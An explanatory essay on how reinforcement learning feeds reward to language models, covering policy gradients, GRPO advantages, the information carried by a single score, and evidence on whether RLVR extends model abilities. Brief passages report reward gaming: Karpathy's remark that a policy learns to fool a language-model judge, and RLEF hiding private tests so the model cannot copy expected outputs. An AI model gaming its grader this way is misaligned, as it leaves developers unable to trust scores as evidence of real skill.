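# Does Keeping the Reward out of a Language Model's Context Limit What Reinforcement Learning Can Teach It?

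## What does a language model receive when it is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a grader scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the program to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it after a model has studied a huge body of writing and learned to predict text. At first they used it mainly to make answers more helpful, with scores that reflected human preferences. They now also use it heavily for mathematics, programming and other work that software can check.

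In standard reinforcement learning, the model never reads its score. The score only determines how training changes the model's weights. Some researchers think this discards most of the information a grader could give the model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call the single score an "information bottleneck" in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, and several groups now put error messages, criteria or written criticism in the text the model reads. To judge whether withholding the score limits what a model can learn, we need to know what information reaches the model during training and how.

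### Tokens, context and weights

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The context is the text the model takes as input at each step: the prompt, the answer so far, and anything else the software has inserted. The weights are the model's stored numerical parameters, billions of them or more, which turn a context into probabilities. They change during training but stay fixed while the model answers a question.

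The outcome of an earlier attempt can therefore affect a later answer only if someone writes it into the context or if training has changed the weights because of it.

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, written π(y | x). One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. The reward R(x, y) scores the rollout, and a scalar reward is a single number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on training language models, illustrates the older, general form of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that learns when to switch on a heater. In that setting, a reward can follow every action. A language model's response usually gets one score for the whole, although writing it may have involved choosing hundreds or thousands of tokens.

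### One training step

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of many such training runs, divides a step into six stages. First, the trainer picks a batch of prompts. The policy then writes several rollouts for each prompt, while the software records the probability the policy gave to each token it chose. Next, a reward function scores the finished rollouts, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running tests on code. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others for the same prompt. It then runs the model once over the finished text to find how probable each token is under the current weights, and combines those probabilities with the advantages into a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Last, it changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces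 the loss, and the updated policy writes the next rollouts.

The score first exists at the third stage, after the model has finished writing. At the fifth stage, the model processes its answer again, but the text still contains only the prompt and the answer. The score multiplies the result of that processing.

The mathematics makes this exact. Training aims to raise the expected reward J, which for one prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y | x) · R(x, y). A change in the weights changes the probabilities and leaves R alone. The gradient of J, the direction in which it rises fastest as the weights change, is therefore the sum of R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x). Nobody can list every possible answer, but there is a way round: ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, and a sum weighted by π is just an average over answers drawn from the policy. The result is the policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement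 Learning from Human Feedback*, derives at length:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

E is the average over sampled answers. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the weight change that makes answer y more likely, and the reward scales that change.

R enters this formula only as a value. The calculation is the same however the grader arrived at that value, so the grader can be a unit test, a person or another model. But this means the update also leaves out any reasons the grader had, which is the complaint against the method.

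### A worked example

With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw formula gives a noisy estimate: successes push the weights and failures contribute nothing. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, a reference level of reward, and the difference is the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, as Lambert notes, and makes individual estimates less erratic. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward:

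Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Some later versions drop the division, because it inflates the weight of questions on which nearly all or nearly none of the attempts succeed. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the policy makes four attempts. The first ends in 408, which is correct, and the others end in wrong numbers. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. In the simpler version, subtracting the mean gives the first attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The update makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely, with each of the three weighted a third as heavily as the first. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, would change the advantages to 1.73 and −0.58 but keep their signs and ratio. If all four attempts had failed, every advantage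 would be zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, so the baseline does depend on the answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is harmless, because it shrinks the average gradient by a constant factor, here to three quarters of its size, without changing its direction.

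One of the failed attempts correctly works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 398. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the advantage multiplies every term. The correct partial products therefore receive the same −0.25 as the addition error. In the successful attempt, a pointless detour would receive the same 0.75 as the decisive step. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and its basic version applied a single advantage to all the tokens of an answer.

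This is less limiting than it sounds, for two reasons. First, equal pushes do not produce equal changes, because the gradient is tiny for a token that the policy was already 99 per cent likely to choose and much larger for a surprising one. Second, the pushes add up across the group. If all four attempts open with the same words, those words receive 0.75 once and −0.25 three times, which sums to zero, so the net effect falls on the places where the attempts diverge. Comparing attempts therefore recovers some of the information that the single number leaves out.

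Trainers can also vary the number within an answer. Shao and colleagues tested a form of GRPO in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. PPO's extra network also gives each token its own advantage. In both methods, these numbers are still used in the update and never appear in the policy's context.

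### Ringer's account of reward

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), an essay for readers in AI safety, Sam Ringer argues that the usual comparison with a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits is wrong for the basic kind of reinforcement learning. In his account, the model acts through a number of episodes, a reward function then rates the actions, and gradient descent changes the parameters so that the better-rated actions become more likely. He asks the reader to imagine that the model is conscious. It would wake with no memories, act, fall unconscious, and wake again with no memories and slightly different inclinations, without ever encountering a reward.

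Ringer's own comparison is grimmer. A trainer asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest, and after enough generations has a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever ate a biscuit. Reward, on this view, selects parameters. It offers no incentive to anything. (Turner had argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a trained model therefore need not have reward as its goal.)

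Ringer's main illustration is a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent still ran to the right. Ringer finds this unsurprising, since the reward selected equally for going to the coin and for going right. A commenter on the essay replied that the biscuit picture explains the result just as well, since a dog that has only ever met sums whose answer is 6 will learn to put its paw on the 6. The reply is sound. Going right always led to the coin in training, so a score that the agent could read would not have shown it which of the two was the goal, though a sentence saying that it was the coin might have.

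Other commenters objected to the analogy itself, arguing that "selection" understates how directed the change is. Gradient descent computes how each weight affects the outcome, whereas breeders need no idea of how a dog's brain produces sitting. Another reader pointed out that the claim depends on what "the model" covers. If it includes the learning algorithm, the system does take in the reward. Ringer's claim holds only for the policy, and he maintains that it holds for PPO too, because the extra network that learns from the rewards isn't used while the policy is acting.

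In the most useful exchange, about memory, a reader asked whether people are any different, since experience also changes them by altering connections in the brain. Someone answered that a person's earlier outputs come back as input, while in reinforcement learning a model's outputs pass through a reward function and then gradient descent, which is "a much noisier channel". That is a fair description. Ringer is right that the policy does not read its reward, but his account does not show that it receives no information about the reward. It receives that information through changes to its weights, and how much of the information is preserved is a separate question.

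### What the model can read during a rollout

The final score stays out of the context, but other feedback can enter it. Many tasks now let a model run code, search or query a database during an attempt, and the software adds the results to the context before the model continues.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case. It trained Meta's Llama models on competitive programming problems, with up to three tries per rollout. After each try, the software ran the code on a set of public tests and added any failures and error messages to the conversation. Once the public tests passed or the tries ran out, a larger set of tests, including private ones, determined the reward: 1 if everything passed and −1 if anything failed, with a penalty of 0.2 for any earlier response without valid code. The model could read the public test errors but not the private tests or the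 reward. The private tests were hidden so that the model could not copy their expected outputs into its next program instead of solving the problem.

The trained models used the content of the error messages. When the researchers substituted messages from an unrelated problem, the models repaired their programs much less reliably.

The update must also treat text returned by the environment differently from text the model wrote. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training models to write database queries, applies a mask that is 1 over tokens the policy wrote and 0 over tokens the database returned. The returned rows stay in the context, where later tokens can depend on them, but they contribute nothing to the loss. Without the mask, training would push the model to predict the contents of the database. *MURPHY* (2025), which trains models to program, likewise applies the final reward to the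 tokens the policy generated and masks the feedback from running the code. A single rollout can therefore give the model feedback in two ways. The model can read an error message in its context, and the reward can then update its weights, which also affects how it responds to future error messages.

### In-context learning and distillation

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay fixed. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) traces the first systematic demonstration to GPT-3 (2020) and gives the standard example of a model translating a new word after reading a few pairs of English and French words in its prompt. How this works is still partly unclear. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that, for the building blocks of such models, reading a piece of context gives the same output as leaving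 it out and making a particular small change to the weights. The computer never makes that change, which depends on the context and the current token, so nothing learned this way remains once the software clears the conversation.

Distillation trains a student model to match the predictions of a teacher model. The teacher assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, so the student gets feedback at each position instead of one score at the end. The teacher and student can be the same model. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, the teacher has an extra prompt and the student does not. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes an answer without the extra text, and its probabilities at each token are compared with those of a teacher that has read the text. Training reduces the difference,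 so the student learns to answer more as if it had read the text too. When a model learns from its own predictions in this way, the process is called self-distillation, and the copy that reads the extra text is called the self-teacher.

### Number or words, prompt or update

Feedback can thus vary in content, place, timing and persistence, which are easy to confuse. A scalar reward can show that a program failed, while text feedback, meaning words about an attempt, can show that it divided by zero on line 73. Feedback can go into the context, for example in the prompt, or into the weight update. A criterion can come before an attempt, whereas a verdict on that attempt can help only the next one. The effect of feedback may last in the weights or disappear with the context. Song and colleagues point out that users mostly want a good answer the first time, with no critic at hand. Lasting learning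 should therefore be measured by first-attempt accuracy, the share of tasks that the model gets right when it answers once with no feedback in its context.

| Feedback | Content | Place | Timing | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in GRPO | Number | Update | After the attempt | Lasting |
| Error message during a rollout | Words | Prompt | Between two tries | Gone when the context ends |
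| Target score or criterion | Number or words | Prompt | Before the attempt | Gone when the context ends |
| Self-distillation from a critique | Words | Self-teacher's prompt, then the update | After the attempt | Lasting |

The complaint that reinforcement learning gives a language model too little information can mean that a single number contains too little, or that the weight update is the wrong place to use feedback. If a model does better after reading a written critique, either explanation could be right, because the critique differs from a numerical reward in both what it contains and where it goes. Cases that change only one of these are better evidence, such as putting a bare number in the prompt or using written feedback to update the weights. The question is whether a policy can learn something lasting from feedback in its context that it could not learn from the same feedback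 used only in the update.

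## How much can one score tell the model?

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures how much a message tells its receiver. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that everyone expected carries less. If a model solves a task with probability p, its pass rate, then the pass/fail score of one attempt carries on average

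H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50 per cent, about 0.47 at 10 per cent and about 0.08 at 1 per cent.

The last figure averages two very unequal events. At a 1 per cent success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts, while each failure carries about 0.014 bits. The formula is symmetrical, so a score also carries little information when the model nearly always succeeds. Partial credit could in theory provide more, up to 3.3 bits if there were ten possible marks and all were equally likely, but a mark that combines several aims may hide which of them the answer missed.

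### What one attempt adds to the update

A weight update consists of millions or billions of numbers, so it might seem able to hold far more than the score behind it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and others at the AI company published in September 2025, gives a short proof that it cannot. The update from one attempt is the gradient term ∇ log π(y | x) multiplied by the advantage, and only the advantage depends on the score. All information about what the grader rewards therefore has to come in through the advantage:

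information about the reward in the update ≤ H(advantage)

An advantage that can take B different values carries at most log₂ B bits. For a pass/fail task, that limit is about one bit per attempt, regardless of the model's size or the length of the attempt.

The proof covers policy gradients, not all reinforcement learning. Schulman's counterexample is model-based learning, in which a program also learns to predict what it will observe next and so could learn much more from each attempt. The limit is also only an upper bound. A policy that never earns a reward learns nothing, because its advantages never vary.

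### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO often reaches that state on hard problems because it compares each attempt only with others at the same problem. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, all eight attempts in a group fail about 92 per cent of the time (0.99 to the eighth power), and the model learns nothing from that group. At 10 per cent, this happens 43 per cent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems the model could learn most from are the most likely to produce such groups.

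Part of this loss comes from GRPO rather than the score. Eight failures carry about 0.12 bits of information, since they rule out eight answers. With a fixed baseline, training would use that information to make each of those answers slightly less likely, but GRPO discards it by subtracting the group's own mean. Still, ruling out eight answers barely narrows the search for the right one. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, illustrates this in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site with a model that has to complete "The sky is". Ordinary training on text gives it the word "blue". With reinforcement learning, it learns that "halcyon" is wrong, then that "serendipity" is wrong, and so on through a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

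### Scores compared with ordinary text

Patel calculates that a model which gives the right word a probability of p gets −log₂ p bits from being shown that word, but at most H(p) bits from a pass/fail score. For an untrained model with 100,000 tokens to choose from, that means 16.6 bits against about 0.0002. The score gives more information once the pass rate is above 50 per cent. Patel thinks an ordinary graph of these values makes reinforcement learning look better than it is, because each tenfold improvement in pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computing. Most of the work of training a model from scratch therefore happens at pass rates far below 1 per cent, where scores give almost no information.

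This explains several common practices in training models. People use reinforcement learning after pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text, because by then the model succeeds often enough for scores to be informative. They arrange tasks from easy to hard. In games, they have a program play against copies of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near one half.

The gap between reinforcement learning and pre-training widens when the length of each attempt is counted. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model gets at most 16 bits of information from each token of text, and about 3 bits during most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single bit. Ord guesses that it would write a million for a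 software task that takes a person an hour and a half. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Both writers qualify the argument. Ord notes that these are ceilings, which a model may not reach with either method. He also notes that some bits are more valuable than others, since a success or failure always bears on the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters. Patel adds that text rarely records the thinking people used to notice and fix a mistake, least of all for mistakes peculiar to language models. Ord guesses that the shortage of bits will limit models' breadth, so that they become very good at what their developers train them on and gain less elsewhere. The bit counts alone do not establish this hypothesis.

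### Karpathy's complaint

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked Karpathy, a former Tesla and OpenAI researcher, about a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business succeeded. She would have learned far more than that one fact. Karpathy replied that reinforcement learning has nothing comparable, and called it "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including those in mistaken steps.

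In his example, the hundred scores carry about 19 bits in total. His other objection, about the wrong turns, is partly a problem of noise, which comparing many attempts reduces. The shortage of bits is a separate problem that averaging within the same hundred attempts can't fix.

Karpathy said that a person who had solved the problem would go back over the work and decide which parts had gone well. He wants a similar review stage for models, in which the model would read its attempts and their results, write down an explicit lesson, and keep it in the prompt for later tasks until further training moved it into the weights. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he calls this "system prompt learning" and compares it to what the brain does during sleep. When Patel asked why developers don't score every step instead, Karpathy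 answered that nobody knows how to grade a partial solution automatically and reliably, and that a policy soon learns to fool a language model used as the judge.

However, he does not think reinforcement learning fails. The Decoder also reports that he expects its use to keep growing. In his review of 2025, excerpted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he credited reinforcement learning with problem-solving strategies that models developed spontaneously, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

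### The same number in a prompt

A review stage would change how the model can use the score, but the same zero would still carry only 0.08 bits, whether it is used in the update or placed in the prompt. In the attempt at 17 × 24, for example, the model found 340 and 68 correctly but added them to get 398. GRPO would make all of the attempt's tokens slightly less likely. A model that reads the attempt with a 0 beside it can check the addition, find 408, and note that it should be careful with carrying. The score supplied less than one bit of that, and the arithmetic was already in the weights.

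So the limit comes from what the feedback contains. Putting a score in context can help a model interpret it, and the benefit may be large where the model already knows most of what it needs. But it cannot provide information that is in neither the score nor the model. If the reviewer also reads an error message or a correct solution, it has more information, but then the content of the feedback has changed as well as its location.

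### How many bits does a skill need?

A low ceiling matters only if the skill needs more than the ceiling allows, and some experiments suggest the skill may need very little. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each large table of weights is the product of two thin tables, whose width is the rank. At rank 1, one is a single column and the other a single row, which leaves about 3 million trainable numbers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

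The company trained this model on two sets of mathematics problems with a basic policy gradient, tried a range of learning rates for each rank, and compared the results with training all the weights. It chose Llama over the Qwen models because their pre-training had included material that improves their mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what came from reinforcement learning. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full training. In supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, small ranks fell behind once the examples exceeded their capacity.

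Schulman had expected this from the bit count. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores carried at most 320,000 bits, which the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 addition could easily store. The experiment is consistent with that estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the addition could also have stored ten bits per attempt, given earlier findings that networks can hold about 2 bits per parameter.

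Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Before training, they fixed the directions in which the weights could move, partly at random. They then trained a handful of numbers, shared by every layer, that set how far the weights moved. Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83 per cent.

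The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent in another. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 after training 13 numbers, 53.2 after training 196, and 55.2 when GRPO trained all 7.6 billion.

The final change to the model consisted of thirteen 16-bit numbers, which can hold at most 208 bits. The GSM8K run produced about 90,000 scores, which could have carried hundreds of times more information than that change could store. Morris and colleagues argue that so small a change can succeed because of how reinforcement learning separates signal from noise. Over repeated sampling, the features of an answer that matter to the reward consistently correlate with it, while the rest cancel out. Supervised training has no score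 to distinguish the features of an example that matter, so it has to store the wording along with the method.

But 208 bits cannot hold much mathematics. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Their comparisons between models fit this explanation. Small updates worked better on larger models, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen's pre-training included similar problems. A few bits can evidently bring out an ability that pre-training has made easy to elicit, but the tests, which were all in mathematics, leave open what a few bits can do for abilities that are harder to elicit.

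### Speed or reach

Taken alone, the number of bits in each score limits how fast the model learns. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a model needs about twelve times as many attempts to collect the same information as at 50 per cent, which is slow but possible. At one in a million, a training run may never produce a success, so the low pass rate can also limit what the model is able to learn.

Programs have learned things from win-or-lose scores that no person had shown them. Patel mentions move 37, a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that no expert expected. Self-play kept AlphaGo's odds of winning near even during training, but a language model facing a fixed set of hard problems has no such opponent. The main dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which software checks the answers, is now whether scores extend a model's abilities or only make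 existing ones more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems, giving both versions the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is first-attempt accuracy, and with k in the hundreds, the measure approximates the range of problems a model can solve at all. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when k was small. As k grew, the models without RLVR caught up and then overtook them, in one case by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

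They also listed which problems each version had solved. On a 30-question competition paper, an untrained Qwen2.5 model solved 23 questions, and its trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model had solved all but one of them. A model with hundreds of attempts can guess a numerical answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind successes on the hardest questions. For most of these questions, they found at least one valid solution from the untrained model.

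By contrast, a model distilled from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better at every value of k than it had before training. It learned from those solutions through weight updates and answered the test questions with nothing extra in its prompt. If RLVR lacked something, richer content in the updates was enough to supply it.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. They thought longer training, better exploration or several rounds of interaction with an environment might change the result. When they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly.

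### Replies and newer results

The main reply was *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can widen the range of problems a model solves. Later results include evidence both for and against this.

| Study | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@k, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, hard mathematics | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% (k = 256) |
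| Cai and colleagues, average of 15 comparisons with ordinary RLVR | 8.0% → 12.8% | 49.0% → 48.5% (k = 256) |
| Verma, Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (k = 64) |
| Bangera and Gupta | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (k = 256) |

Some of these differences are small. Verma concludes flatly that RLVR does not expand what a model can do, but the figures are consistent with the trained model solving one fewer problem on a 30-problem test. The average from Cai and colleagues combines widely varying results, from a 24-point gain for one model on a competition paper to an 18-point loss for another on a broader test. When they trained the models on a few worked solutions from a teacher before using reinforcement learning, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the starting models.

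In the last row of the table, both measures went up. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, nevertheless argue that the model had the ability before training, since the untrained model solved 94.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts. They also trained simple detectors to find signs of a reasoning mistake in the model's internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well at all 13 training stages examined, so the model had apparently not become better at representing mistakes.

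Pass@k cannot settle that question because it cannot distinguish an absent solution from a rare one. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 23 per cent chance of solving it within 256. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the chance is 92 per cent. Training that raises the success rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred makes the problem look newly solvable, and the opposite change makes it look lost, though the model could produce the solution both before and after. A rise from 1 per cent to 90 per cent is learning for someone who wants a correct answer the first time, even if pass@256 barely moves.

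*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why training would make some solutions rarer. Suppose a model has two strategies, algebra and drawing a diagram. Algebra solves 60 per cent of the problems, drawing solves the other 40 per cent, and the model picks each strategy half the time. Its first-attempt accuracy is 50 per cent. Training favours the strategy that succeeds more often, so the model might shift to using algebra 80 per cent of the time. First-attempt accuracy then rises to 56 per cent, but the chance of solving a diagram problem on the first attempt falls from one half to one fifth. With two attempts per problem, the untrained model solves 75 per cent of the problems on average, and the trained model solves 72 per cent.

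Liu proves that whenever each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder to solve. No problem has to become harder if one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem. Liu also says that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but this is assumed in the mathematics, which starts from a fixed list of strategies and lets training change only how often the model uses each.

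In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to explain why prolonged training widens a model's range in some subjects and narrows it in others. They pre-trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits common and others rare, and then applied GRPO. Training on mostly common digits narrowed the range of images that the network could classify within several attempts. Training on rare digits widened that range until the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no such narrowing.

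With language models, they found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Hard problems produced small overall gains but most extended what the model could solve, and long training on them caused forgetting. The forgetting can outweigh the gain in a familiar subject like school mathematics, but in an unfamiliar one the model has little to forget, so longer training can extend what it can solve. This would reconcile *ProRL* with Yue and colleagues, though a digit classifier is only a rough proxy for a model that reasons in words.

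In November 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved several major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The proofs are a clear example of reach, but the companies have not disclosed how they trained the models. Outsiders cannot tell how much the models learned from scores or from worked solutions, or how much the proofs depended on feedback the models read while working, so the proofs do not settle the dispute.

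## Can a model learn a trade-off that it is never told?

People usually want an answer to be right, short, and careful where a mistake could do harm, but these aims sometimes conflict. Developers usually grade each aim and add the grades into one number. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, minus 0.3 if it is too long and minus 0.3 if it omits a warning that the reader needs. A right answer that is too long but includes the warning then scores 0.7, and so does a short one that omits it. The score doesn't show which aim the answer missed, or how much weight the grader gives brevity compared with safety.

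Real training runs merge scores like this. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, scores each attempt by adding the quality of the final answer, from 0 to 1, to 0.25 times a measure of how far the search progressed. An answer of quality 0.8 after a search that made no progress scores 0.8, and so does an answer of quality 0.6 after a search that made 0.8 of the possible progress. The researchers set this trade-off before the training began. They chose 0.25 partly by applying several values to 3,840 saved attempts and checking how often each value would have reversed the ranking of two attempts at the same question.

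### Different faults with the same score

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a grader must give many different chains of reasoning the same number, because there are far more long chains of reasoning than numbers. In its example, two attempts to solve 2x + 5 = 13 each include a bad step that receives 0.2. One continues with 2x = 13 + 5, which gets a sign wrong, and the other jumps straight to x = 3 without showing any working. A written comment could point out the wrong sign in the first and the missing algebra in the second.

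The complaint is stronger when there are several aims. A model that scores 0.7 in the opening example might need to shorten its answer or add a warning, and the score is equally consistent with both. An employee whose manager wrote "good, but half the length next time" would know what to change after one attempt, and would also learn something about the manager's priorities. A policy needs many attempts to learn the same thing, if it can learn it at all.

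Zhang and colleagues tested the value of written feedback with STRIDE, a method that trains two models together. One solved problems, and the other, a verifier, commented on each step of the solution. When the solver failed, the software restarted it from several points up to the first mistake, with the comments in its context. The final reward still depended only on whether the solution was right or wrong. After 200 training steps, a Qwen model averaged 51.1 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.1 per cent for TANGO, an earlier method that turns the verifier's comments into numerical scores for each step, and 37.0 per cent for ordinary GRPO. The verifiers in STRIDE and TANGO were about equally accurate.

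But STRIDE also changed where attempts began. On one benchmark, GRPO reached 74.6 per cent and the full method reached 84.6. Restarting from several earlier steps without written guidance reached 79.1, nearly half of the gain. The only aim in these experiments was a correct answer, so they are evidence that comments help a model find its mistakes, but they don't show that a model can't learn to balance two aims.

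### What many attempts reveal

The objection considers one attempt at a time, whereas training compares many. Let the merged score be R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, where R₁ and R₂ grade two aims and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Averages and gradients both pass through a sum, so the policy gradient is

∇J = w₁∇J₁ + w₂∇J₂

On average, the merged score produces the same update as grading each aim separately, working out an update for each, and adding those updates with the weights used in the merged score.

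Four attempts at one question are enough to see it. Leave the warning aside, so that a right answer earns 1 and a long one loses 0.3. The mean score is 0.35, which gives these advantages:

| Attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Right and long | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | −0.35 |
| Wrong and long | −0.3 | −0.65 |

The advantages of the two right answers add up to 1.0, and those of the two short answers add up to 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. So the group as a whole pushes the model towards right answers and towards short ones in the ratio 1 to 0.3. This is the ratio the grader uses, although no single score was enough to work it out.

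A fixed trade-off also takes little information to learn. Picking one weight out of a hundred possible values takes 6.6 bits, and a training run with tens of thousands of scored attempts can supply many times that. The model may never represent the figure 0.3, but it learns to favor shorter answers where they reduce accuracy only slightly, which for most purposes is what the developer wanted.

### When comparison fails

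The reply depends on the attempts varying in the right ways. Suppose that, on some kind of question, the policy's long answers are always right and its short ones always wrong. They score 0.7 and 0, so the update favours length even though the grader penalises it. This is reasonable for these attempts, because the correct answers earn more than the length penalty takes away. But the policy can't learn from these scores whether the length itself mattered, and it may go on writing long answers to questions that don't need them. More attempts of the same kind won't help. CoinRun had the same problem, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

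Exploration can also fail in a simpler way, when every attempt is long. Every score then includes the same −0.3, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, so the model learns nothing about brevity until it happens to write something short. The same is true of any fault that all the attempts share, however heavily the grader penalizes it. Asking for a short answer in the prompt would probably produce the missing variety in length at once.

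In both cases, better data could in principle fix the merged score, but no amount of data can fix it when the weights change from one question to the next and the prompt doesn't indicate the change.

### A guessing game with a hidden penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, supply a clean example. Their subject is the tendency of models to make up answers, which they blame partly on tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. Under such marking a guess can only help. They propose tests that state a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

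q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9.

If a model is 70 per cent likely to be right, answering scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points at t = 0.5 and 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 points at t = 0.9. Suppose the two cases are equally common and the prompts look the same.

| Policy | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Average |
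|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only at t = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

A policy that cannot see t cannot follow the last row. If it answers at random some fraction of the time, it earns that fraction of −0.8. Its best option is to always abstain, which earns 0, unless the severe penalty applies to fewer than one question in six, when it should always answer. If the prompt states t, a policy can earn 0.2.

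To behave differently in the two cases, the model needs information about the penalty in its context before it answers. Without that information the prompts are identical, and identical prompts give identical probabilities whatever the weights are. This loss therefore doesn't depend on the amount of feedback. During training, a −1 or a −9 after each mistake would reveal the penalty, and the update could use it, but the resulting policy would still treat both cases the same. Showing the model its score afterwards would help with the next question only if the penalty stayed the same.

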